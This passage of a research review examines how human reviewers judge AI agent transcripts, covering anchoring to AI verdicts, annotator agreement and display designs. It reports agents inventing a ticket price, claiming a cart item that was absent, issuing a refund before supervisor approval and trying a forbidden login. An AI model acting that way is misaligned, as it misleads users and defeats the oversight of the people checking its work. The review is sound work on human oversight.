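Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured how people's judgements of agent runs changed after they saw an AI reviewer's verdict. At least two annotators read each of 106 runs by a web-browsing agent and judged whether the task had succeeded and whether the process was sound. They then saw the AI reviewer's verdict and reasons, and could revise their judgements. They changed 34 outcome judgements, about a sixth of the total, and 33 of those changes were towards the AI reviewer's verdict, as were 24 of the 25 changes to process judgements.

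Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of a parcel shop's services because it sounded normal. After reading the AI reviewer's reasons, the annotator rechecked the screenshots and found that none of them showed those services. Another run looked sound because the agent had set all the right filters for a used car, but a cheaper car was visible in the results.

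The study can't show how many of the 33 changes were corrections and how many came from deference. That would require knowing the right verdict independently of both the annotators and the AI reviewer. Rosset and colleagues read the changes as evidence that their AI reviewer notices failures people miss, and their examples support this reading. But a persuasive AI reviewer that was often wrong could produce the same lopsided pattern.

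The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs before the reveal and 18 after it, yet kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Most changed verdicts went from success to failure, which made failure verdicts more common and raised the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 52% to 64%.

Rosset and colleagues' AI reviewer agreed with human annotators on outcomes with a kappa of 0.39 before the annotators saw its verdicts, compared with 0.57 between annotators. After they saw the verdicts, its kappa with them was 0.58. Rosset and colleagues conclude from the 0.58 that the AI reviewer agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which seems to fit judgements made after seeing the AI's verdicts better than independent ones.

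### Verdict, evidence or neither

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that had the independent answers the web-agent study lacked. People judged whether single sentences written by an AI model were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already looked for sources, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers divided people into ten groups of about 72. One worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts or versions of the fact-checker's output.

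The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so people had many chances to be misled.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% | No significant gain |
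| Verdict alone | Significantly above 71.3% | No significant change | No significant gain |

Evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped people more when the AI was right but made them rely on it too much when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A bare verdict did less measurable harm than a verdict with an explanation. People may find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with reasons, though the study doesn't test why.

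People also relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score, even without any reasoning. Seeing two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt another group, possibly because people ignored the outputs.

Which display works best depends on how often the AI is right. Jain and colleagues report that the form of assistance that helped most on their full dataset, where the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, was different from the one that helped most on low-confidence sentences. A company most needs human reviewers for hard cases, where the scanner is wrong more often, so a scanner's good overall accuracy may not justify showing reviewers its verdicts.

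In a later round with the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than those working alone. Professional reviewers may be more like this practised group than like the beginners.

Judging a sentence is also much simpler than judging an agent run. A fact-checker's evidence is a few quotations from websites, but the evidence in a transcript may be a step the agent never took. An AI reviewer that selects passages for a person to read can therefore mislead by leaving something out, even if it gives no verdict. The results are a good reason to try giving transcript reviewers evidence without verdicts, but they don't show how large the gain would be.

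### Showing the label first, last or not at all

Showing reviewers the automatic label before they read the transcript saves the most time because it tells them what to look for, and a reviewer with a thousand runs may have no alternative. But the reviewer's agreement is then weak evidence that the label is right.

If the reviewer sees the label last, they read the run, record a verdict, then compare it with the scanner's and revise it if they were wrong. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling texts in several languages, adopted this order to avoid anchoring and found that the model sometimes caught examples people had overlooked. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on AI advice less often when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. The drawback is that the reviewer has to read every run properly, including the ones the scanner got right.

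A reviewer who never sees the scanner's label can't benefit from what the scanner detected. However, hiding the label is the only way to get a clean measurement of the scanner, because the label then can't influence the reviewer's verdict.

None of these studies compares the three arrangements on agent transcripts, so the choice rests partly on judgement. For an audit, it seems best to show the label after the reviewer's first verdict, provided the form keeps both that verdict and the revised one. If the reviews are used to measure a scanner, reviewers should never see its labels. When there are too many runs to read, a company can use labels to choose which ones to open and show the reviewer the relevant passages without the label.

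Hiding the scanner's verdict has little effect if reviewers can guess it. When a queue contains only flagged runs, reviewers know that each one is under suspicion. Mixing in unflagged runs at random solves this and gives reviewers a chance to find violations the scanner missed.

### How well people agree about agent runs

Published agreement figures for agent runs vary from perfect to little better than chance. They depend heavily on what people were judging and what they had in front of them. Besides the studies already described, four others give useful figures:

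- In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people separately labelled the types of error in runs on reasoning tasks.
- Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three people look for the step that caused each failed run to fail.
- For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for failed coding runs, and two people separately reviewed and finalised each draft.
- In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, two people reviewed the reference answers in AgentMonBench, a benchmark for finding agents' consequential choices.

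| What people judged | Source | Agreement | Shared aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was correct | Adeniji and colleagues | 100%, kappa 1.00 | Answer key, marked tool errors |
| Whether the agent verified a result | Adeniji and colleagues | 75%, kappa 0.29 | Answer key, marked tool errors |
| Whether a web task succeeded | Rosset and colleagues | 79%, kappa 0.57 | AI-written criteria without scores |
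| Whether the process was sound | Rosset and colleagues | 73%, kappa 0.45 | AI-written criteria without scores |
| Which types of error occurred | *AlphaDiana* | 87%, kappa 0.47 | List of error types |
| Which step caused the failure, customer service | Qi and colleagues | 91%, kappa 0.91 | Three AI suggestions |
| Which step caused the failure, coding | Qi and colleagues | 67%, kappa 0.67 | Three AI suggestions |
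| How a coding run failed | *Failure as a Process* | Kappa 0.78–0.94 | One AI draft |
| AgentMonBench reference answers | *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* | 92–94% "final agreement" | AI-written candidates in at least one of three parts |

In the web-agent study, people agreed less about process than about outcome. Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is more subjective, because judging it means deciding how well an agent should have done in the circumstances. Under their guidelines, an agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page gets full marks for process, although the task failed. Some of the disagreement also came from turning scores into verdicts. The annotators scored each run's process from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 or more counted as sound. Their scores differed by 0.21 on average, so two people with similar opinions could easily reach opposite verdicts.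 Kappa was 0.36 for these verdicts, compared with 0.45 for their direct yes-or-no answers.

The figures for locating a failed step look much better, but they need more qualification. The task is hard because one failed run can contain many errors. Qi and colleagues describe an airline agent that offered to upgrade only a customer's outbound flight, although the policy required the same cabin on the whole booking. The agent then made several failed payment attempts. The offer had already caused the run to fail, but a reviewer might blame the payments because they are closer to the end. In a sample of 50 failed runs from older benchmarks, the researchers counted an average of 7.6 errors per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one that caused each failure.

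Before choosing a step, the annotators saw suggestions from three AI models that had been given the correct specification and told how the run had failed. Each model's suggestion matched the final label in only 31–77% of cases, so no single model determined the result. But people who see the same short list of suggestions before choosing will agree more often than people who see none.

The coding figure also excludes the hardest runs. Annotators labelled 110 runs, and in 24 of them no two people chose the same step. Qi and colleagues dropped those 24 and calculated agreement on the other 86. Including them would lower pairwise agreement from 67% to about 52%, which is still far better than chance because a coding run in this set has about 120 steps to choose from. With so many options, kappa is about the same as raw agreement, whereas for a rare yes-or-no label such as "verified" it is much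 lower than raw agreement.

For the sample of 50 runs from older benchmarks, three annotators also judged whether the agent had repaired each smaller error, relied on it or never used it again. Their kappa was only 0.38. They had to follow each error through the rest of the run to decide.

The highest kappas for a set of several labels, 0.78 to 0.94, come from the study in which both people worked from the same AI draft. The error labels in *AlphaDiana*, which were made separately, reached only 0.47. The labels and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the draft raised agreement. But if both people left a plausible mistake in the draft uncorrected, that would count as agreement.

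### Agreement with an AI reviewer

Researchers often argue that an AI reviewer is good enough if it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. In *AlphaDiana*, the AI reviewer's average kappa with the two annotators was 0.54, slightly above the 0.47 between the annotators. However, its labels matched one annotator's 91.5% of the time and the other's 84.5%. It may have learned to label like one of them, and the comparison doesn't show which annotator was right.

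A panel of AI reviewers has the same difficulty. In *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs. They all agreed on 766 and split two to one on 346, and people settled the remaining 384. Even when all the models agree, they can miss the same thing.

Another task for human reviewers is to check an AI reviewer's findings against a list of known errors. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), annotators confirmed that AI reviewers had pointed to the right place for 241 of 281 errors that experts had already marked. This result shows how many known errors the AI reviewers could find, but not whether two people reading the runs from scratch would have marked the same 281.

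High agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee correct labels. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, and Rosset and colleagues report 89.3% agreement between its annotators. They also had an expert recheck 30 runs labelled as successes, and the expert rejected 8. In one of these, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. The recheck was done by one person using Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, so it is no more final than the original labels. Still, it shows that a second team can dispute about a quarter of the labels in a sample from a dataset with high agreement.

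### Agreement after discussion

Annotation projects often settle disagreements through discussion. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) includes guidelines for marking the step where a run went wrong. Under these guidelines, annotators note any labels they are unsure of, and the group discusses and votes on them. This is a sensible way to produce one label per run because discussion brings out evidence that one person missed.

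Agreement reached through discussion doesn't measure how reliable the reviewers are, though. Suppose two people disagree on 20 of 100 runs and then talk until they have settled every one. Their final agreement is 100%, and it would also be 100% if they had started out disagreeing on 60. One reviewer may have prevailed because they had the better argument, or just because they were more senior. The final figure also doesn't show whether a third person would assign the same labels.

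Independence matters because a second reviewer is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of violations, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same violation only 4% of the time. If the second reviewer defers to the first, both miss it 20% of the time, and the company has paid for two reviews to get the protection of one. (In practice some violations are hard for everyone, so even separate reviewers will do worse than 4%.)

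AgentMonBench reports final agreement of 447 of 484 in one part of the benchmark, 468 of 500 in another and 93 of 100 in the third. The second reviewer didn't see the first one's labels, which is a strength. But in the first part, both reviewers were assessing explanations that a model had written. In the second, the original review didn't change the meaning of 486 of the 500 drafts, so there may have been little to disagree about. The figures are also raw percentages, and because they measure final agreement, they don't show how often two people would have agreed initially.

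This is easy to fix if each reviewer records a verdict alone and someone calculates agreement from those first verdicts before any discussion. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) follows a similar principle. The second reviewer in its main labelling was a language model, so the paper reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 as agreement between a person and a model. It then relies on a separate check in which a second person labelled a sample without seeing any earlier labels.

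### What should accompany a label

Adeniji and colleagues propose that anyone reporting an automatic label should also give the evidence for it, whether the scanner's question applied to the run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction. Their results show what goes wrong when one is missing.

The evidence for a label should point to particular steps. A reviewer who sees "verified" alongside the two matching calculator calls can tell within seconds whether the agent was checking its work or repeating steps without making progress, rather than having to search the whole run, as they would with the label alone.

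Recording applicability separates cases where the answer is "no" from cases where there was nothing to judge. In the pilot, one model, gpt-oss-20b, received 17 errors, and the program that tracked wrong values couldn't determine whether the model had used 12 of them. If the researchers had recorded those 12 as "not used", the model would have seemed to resist errors that may never have mattered to its answer.

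The result also depended on the scanner's version, so the version belongs in the record too. After the researchers improved the scanner, the number of undecided cases for nemotron-3-ultra fell from 56 of 155 to 6 of 155 on the same transcripts.

An interrupted run can look like an ordinary failure. Nemotron-3-ultra was correct in 83.1% of all its arithmetic runs and 95.3% of those where it gave an answer. The runs without an answer had hit the step limit or stopped early. With gpt-oss-20b, the serving software sometimes failed to recognise a tool call and returned it as plain text, which ended the run. Counting those runs as wrong would have put the model's score at 52% on the chemistry questions without planted errors, but it scored 97% on the runs that the software handled properly.

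A human correction should be stored alongside the original label instead of replacing it. If reviewers overwrite labels, nobody can measure how often the scanner was wrong or notice that it keeps making the same mistake. Recording whether the reviewer saw the label before judging also helps, because agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct if the reviewer saw it first.

For the refund transcript, a label that a reviewer could check might look like this:

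| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Policy violated |
| Rule | A supervisor must approve refunds above $200 before payment |
| Evidence | Event 5: refund sent at 10:02:09. Event 6: approval arrived at 10:03:40 |
| Applicability | The rule applies, because the refund was $240 |
| Run complete | Yes, it ended with the message to the customer |
| Scanner | Name and version |
| Human correction | None |

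Suppose a reviewer then finds in the approval system's log that the supervisor clicked "approve" at 10:02:07, before the payment. They would enter "complied" as the correction, cite the log, and note that they had seen the scanner's label first. The original entry would stay in the record, where the scanner's developers could see that their program needs the time of the decision as well as the time the answer arrived.

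## How presentation changes reviewers' accuracy

Most reviewers see a display of a transcript rather than the raw version the harness wrote. The display might list every step, draw the steps as a diagram or replace them with a summary. In several experiments, better displays made reviewers faster and more confident, but there is much less evidence that they help reviewers catch wrong answers.

The most detailed evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. Each study had 12 participants and tested displays for Magentic-UI, the interface for a web-browsing agent.

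### The standard list of steps

Magentic-UI's standard display lists the agent's planned steps and actions, with summaries and screenshots, and ends with a final answer. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave the agent alone and come back to it. That seems close to ordinary use, since developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little live monitoring, and reviewing the agent's work afterwards was the most visible form of oversight.

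Many of the final results were wrong:

| Task | Wrong final results | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The log claimed an item that wasn't in the cart |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price |

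(The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit a technical fault.)

In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two. The browser view in the same interface would have shown the mistake, but the participant had no reason to look at it after reading the log.

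In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a similar finding from a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, where the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

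These figures describe the person and the agent together, since participants could edit the plan or try again. The study tested only one display, so it can't show how many errors the list caused. Many participants looked mainly at the final result, and some opened the details only if something in the result seemed unlikely. Such a reader has no reason to check a plausible ticket price, even if the agent guessed it. One participant did notice a warning sign, that the agent wasn't on the official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

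### Users who change their minds about what is right

Some participants also disagreed with the researchers about what counted as a mistake, or changed their own minds about it. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough". Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu.

The aquarium charged a different price every day. Three participants noticed this, and between them they wanted the average, highest and weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State and so didn't qualify for resident prices. Only two participants found out, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. The researchers accepted default choices like these unless a participant had said otherwise, so a stricter standard could have counted more than 10 of the 12 results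 as wrong.

The agent's assumptions about residency seem to have depended on how each website was laid out. On the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed the user wasn't a resident. On a children's museum's website, which listed all the prices on one page, it consistently assumed the user was a resident. Either assumption could give a family the wrong total, though neither is an error in itself.

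A user can't specify every such choice in advance, and an agent that asked about all of them would be too annoying to use. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues instead tried listing the choices afterwards for the user to check.

### Flowchart, cited text or checklist

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run:

- The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes, joined in order.
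- The cited text described the answer and how the agent had reached it. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the relevant screenshots.
- The checklist had two parts. Requirements were conditions that a correct answer had to meet, each with a tick if the agent had met it. Assumptions were choices the agent had made that affected the answer.

Participants could always open the full list of steps as well. They judged three answers with each display, two of them wrong, and could reply "yes", "no" or "insufficient information". The paper reports percentages, from which the counts below follow:

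| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The checklist did best on both measures, so it didn't simply make people more suspicious. But it was also the slowest by more than two minutes. Participants turned to the full list of steps eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text, because the checklist gave them little idea of what the agent had done. Some of the extra catches may therefore come from the extra time, or from the full list, rather than from the checklist. (The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons, so they are longer than a review would normally take.)

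The comparison between displays is also weak because each display had its own tasks. With only two wrong answers per display, one obvious mistake could make a display look good. Scoring also differed between displays. The researchers decided before the analysis to accept "insufficient information" as a correct reply on some tasks. They accepted it for both wrong answers shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each other display, which may have inflated the accuracy measured for cited text. The study was exploratory, and it seems best to treat its ranking of the three displays as a hypothesis.

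Participants' preferences were also inconclusive. On average, they liked the checklist best and Magentic-UI's full list least, but when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full list came first. People may recognise that they need the detail but dislike reading it.

### How a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

The study's most useful finding may be that six of the twelve participants said they accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical."

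The reasoning seems to go like this:

1. The reviewer reads the agent's steps.
2. They are the steps the reviewer would have taken.
3. So the agent's approach was sound.
4. So the answer is probably right.

The inference from 3 to 4 works only if the agent carried out each step properly, and a flowchart doesn't show whether it did. A flowchart of the aquarium task might list "open the aquarium's website", "find the ticket prices", "multiply by four visits" and "subtract from the cost of annual passes". The plan is good, but the flowchart would look the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

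People can catch a missing step by comparing the agent's steps with their own plan. In one task, which asked for hikes in Yellowstone recommended by people with children, a participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the people who reviewed the hikes had children. So a flowchart may help people notice a missing step, but it is little help when the agent took the right step and did it badly.

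Visible evidence also misled people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others checked only one of a claim's several screenshots, or missed something but believed they had checked thoroughly.

Removing the process from the display doesn't clearly help. Participants found the checklist disorienting without the process, and one complained that the cited text reversed the order of the steps, which made an early error harder to trace. The researchers therefore put the checklist and the full list of steps in one interface.

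### Old interface against new

The new interface kept Magentic-UI's steps and screenshots and added highlights, a short summary with citations, and the checklist. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a red cross that something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark that the answer was unknown.

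Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs by an agent using GPT-5, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks between the interfaces. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per answer. They were right in 35 of 48 judgements (73%) with the old interface and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one.

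The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers participants caught. The counts below are inferred from its results table, which gives separate average times for answers that participants rightly rejected, wrongly accepted, wrongly rejected and rightly accepted.

With each interface, participants judged 24 wrong answers and 24 right ones. For the old interface, the 35 correct judgements are the wrong answers caught plus the right answers accepted. If there were two false alarms, participants accepted 22 right answers and caught 35 − 22 = 13 wrong ones. For the new interface, the table has no entry for false alarms, so participants accepted all 24 right answers and caught 37 − 24 = 13 wrong ones. Multiplying these counts by the published average times gives:

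| Judgement | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer caught | 13 × 270.79 s | 13 × 229.63 s |
| Wrong answer missed | 11 × 251.85 s | 11 × 234.48 s |
| Right answer rejected (false alarm) | 2 × 151.31 s | 0 |
| Right answer accepted | 22 × 208.39 s | 24 × 210.71 s |
| Total divided by 48 | 232.87 s | 221.28 s |

Both results match the paper's overall averages. One false alarm under the old interface would have given an average of 233.67 seconds, and three would have given 232.08, so two is the number that fits. The same counts also reproduce the paper's average confidence scores of 4.17 and 4.60.

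If this is right, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface, and the four-point rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms save work, but they don't protect anyone from an agent's mistakes. The rise is therefore not evidence that the new interface helps people catch errors, though the study is too small to rule out an effect.

### Faster, and more confident when wrong

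The researchers report the other effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. They call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When participants caught a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one (g = −0.65, 95% interval −1.54 to 0.12). The paper concludes that the new interface helped people find errors faster. This is the most likely explanation, but the interval includes zero, so the difference could also be due to chance.

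More worryingly, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in that judgement with the new interface. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.82, compared with 3.64 with the old interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the typical spread of about 1.35 gives a standardized effect size of 0.88, or 0.85 after the small-sample correction. The interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large. The uncertainty is probably even greater, because the calculation treats the 22 judgements as independent when only 12 people made them.

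The averages suggest a further problem that the paper doesn't discuss:

| Average confidence when participants accepted | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| A wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the old interface, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted, so a company could have sent low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer. Confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones with the new interface. The groups were small, but if the pattern holds, the new interface would remove a useful warning sign without catching any more errors.

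Participants' comments partly explain this. They often checked the parts of a task where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, or compared the screenshots with the text, but missed an error elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks also contributed, and one participant complained that a tick makes the system look "100% confident". A column of ticks could plausibly anchor a reviewer as an automatic label does. The new interface changed many things at once, so the study can't show which change raised confidence.

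### What should a display show?

The three studies leave designers with a dispute that nobody has settled. The refund transcript shows what is at stake. Its seven events might appear in any of these forms:

| Display | How the refund run might appear | What a reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of steps | All seven events, with times | Nothing here, but the late approval would be easy to overlook among hundreds of steps |
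| Flowchart | Look up booking, request approval, issue refund, tell customer | The agent didn't wait for an answer |
| Cited text | "The refund was approved and issued", with links to events 5 and 6 | Each link supports its claim, but the approval came second |
| Checklist | "Supervisor approved the refund", with a tick | The approval came after the payment |

A reviewer can find an execution error only if the display contains it, which is the argument for showing every step. Users of coding agents seem to agree. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering*, 12 experienced users valued information about what the agent had done, but they questioned agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions.

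One argument against showing reviewers every step is that most steps are of little use. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had two researchers label 1,177 steps from 96 runs by web agents. Only 297 (25%) helped to trace or verify the final answer. The rest included page loads, scrolling and failed attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that the reasoning an agent displays helps practitioners only when they can keep up with it. In its survey, 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step, while 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring.

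The 25% applies only to outcome verdicts, though. Zhang and colleagues excluded blocked pages and abandoned attempts because they didn't contribute to the answer. If an agent tried to get past a login page it had no permission to use and then gave up, those steps would be irrelevant to the answer but central to the policy verdict, so a display that omits them may hide evidence that reviewers need to judge compliance.

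Summaries such as flowcharts and cited text have the advantage that people will read them. Participants in the second study wanted an overview first and details on demand. A summary is also a good way to find out whether the agent misunderstood the task. It is less useful for finding mistakes in how the agent carried out the task, because a summary detailed enough to reveal a guessed ticket price would be nearly as long as the list of steps.

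Checklists start from the requirements for the result instead of the agent's actions, which should make reviewers less likely to accept a result just because the plan was sensible. Participants also valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. But in these studies, the researchers filled in the requirements from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. A checklist for the pizza order would have confirmed all three items.

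One remedy is to base each tick on tool results or the state of the outside system, such as the contents of the cart for the pizza order. This isn't enough for the refund, because event 6 is a genuine tool result and contains the word "granted". The requirement has to say "approval before payment". Someone should therefore write the requirements from the user's request and the policy before looking at what the agent did. Otherwise the checklist may include only the conditions the agent addressed.

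### Showing what the agent did not find or do

All of these displays mostly describe what happened, but many errors are omissions. In the second study, one participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. This participant thought the other two displays conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". For the aquarium task, a useful entry would be "youth price: not found, estimated".

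Participants also wanted to know whether the agent had failed to find something or had found evidence against it. An agent that finds no gym within 200 metres of a park may have established that there isn't one, or may only have checked one poor map. The new interface therefore marked unknown requirements with a question mark and contradicted ones with a cross.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case where an empty display is informative. An agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia. It took nothing from a web page and wrote in its reasoning that it was answering from "domain knowledge". A reviewer might miss this in a list of steps or a confident answer, but a panel of evidence pages would be blank.

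No display can list everything an agent left undone, because the possibilities are unlimited. A set of requirements narrows them down, since the display can show the evidence for each requirement or leave a visible gap, but the display can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Participants in the third study were aware of this limit. Two took a short list of assumptions as a sign that the overview was incomplete, and one said of the agent's search for sources, "I can't really check that."

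The best design may be a checklist, built from the request and the policy, that links each item to the raw tool call and result and has an entry for anything the agent didn't find. This combines the strengths of the displays above, but nobody has tested it.

### What other user studies found

In 2025, *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) noted how little research there was on tools for debugging groups of agents and on how developers use them. Several studies of viewers for agent runs have appeared since then. They are small, and they measured different things:

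| Study | What people had to do | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Catch a wrong answer | 13 of 24 (inferred) | 13 of 24 (inferred) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replace a wrong answer with the right one | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| *AgentGUI* | Find facts about a run | 80% | 93% |
| *AgentStepper* (2026) | Find a bug in the agent's program | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

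Zhang and colleagues' study is the closest to the Microsoft experiment. Their system picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and shows them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the key passages highlighted. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, using this system for four and an ordinary interface for the other four. The ordinary interface showed the answer and its source links, and both included the full list of steps.

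The results were similar too. Among answers that people got right, the average time fell from 168 to 130 seconds. Confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a 7-point scale. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and for wrong answers the difference was two judgements. The researchers report confidence for all answers together, so we can't tell whether people became more confident in their mistakes.

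Screen recordings showed that people using the ordinary interface often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser. With the new system, they finished half of the correctly answered tasks without leaving it, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary interface. This saved time, but it meant that people did less independent checking. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were correct, which is close to the "reasonable process" reasoning in the Microsoft study.

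The *AgentGUI* study is more encouraging about speed. People took an average of 90 seconds to answer each question about a run with the new viewer and 145 seconds with the old one. (One score of 50% lowered the old viewer's average accuracy.) But the answers to these questions were in the record, whereas a reviewer who quickly finds the youth price entry still has to realise that the agent guessed the price.

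*AgentStepper* had the most promising result for finding errors. It is a debugger for coding agents, which shows each event with a one-sentence summary and displays the changes that the agent made to the code. Six people used it, and six others read the agents' ordinary logs. The two groups did about equally well on questions about a run, with median scores of 67% and 64%. In the search for bugs in two agent programs, though, the debugger group found 6 of 10 and the log group 2 of 12. (The researchers excluded one person from the debugger group because they already knew the agents.)

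The paper reports the difference on both bugs as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers. For each bug, one of six people in the log group succeeded, compared with three of five in the debugger group. By an exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Pooling the two bugs lowers that probability to about 7%. The result is suggestive but needs a larger study.

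*AgentStepper* might help where other tools didn't because it gave people evidence about the outside system that was very hard to get from the log. Much of what the Microsoft interface added was guidance to evidence that was already on the screen. In one of the two programs used to test *AgentStepper*, the bug stopped the agent's changes from reaching the code, although the tool call returned a success message. Someone reading the log would see a successful edit, while someone using the debugger would see that the code hadn't changed.

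*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people working on Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them.

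That study shows that people can be confident and wrong even without green ticks on a checklist, since a passed test may reassure them just as much. It didn't compare displays, so it can't show that a better one would have helped. Together with the *AgentStepper* result, though, it suggests that a display is more likely to improve accuracy if it makes a silent fault visible, for example by showing the actual cart beside the agent's claim about it.

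*From Watching to Steering* disagrees with the Microsoft studies more directly, reporting that its visual display made people both faster and more accurate than ordinary logs did. But ordinary logs are probably easier to improve on than Magentic-UI's plan, summaries and screenshots.

### How far the results apply

The participants in all three Microsoft studies worked for one large technology company and had some experience with agents. Professional auditors might be more careful, and ordinary users less so. The people in the third study also knew that their job was to judge each answer, and they could redo the task in a browser. The researchers think this may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, because someone who redoes the task doesn't depend on either of them. Several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

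The researchers made the checklists, highlights and citations by hand, and automating that work would add mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to select evidence, it found 86% of the pages that people had marked as relevant. About 16% of the passages it highlighted were invalid, in some cases because the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. A reviewer who relies on such highlights could miss relevant pages.

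The second and third studies used questions with one accepted answer, such as which fund had the lowest growth. That makes accuracy easy to measure, but it leaves out the changing standards that the first study found and most of the actions that make an agent risky, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people.

None of the three studies asked participants to judge whether an agent had complied with a policy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer. After an assistant had finished, participants saw a list of the actions it had taken and marked each one as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". But these ratings measure whether the actions matched the user's wishes, and they were based on a list of actions instead of a transcript.

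Policy compliance could be easier or harder to judge than what reviewers assessed in these studies. A written rule gives reviewers a fixed standard, so their own idea of a correct result matters less. But a violation may consist only of two acceptable steps in the wrong order, which the final answer wouldn't show. Researchers would have to test displays on runs like the refund transcript to learn which ones help reviewers catch such violations.

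## Reviewing runs too long to read

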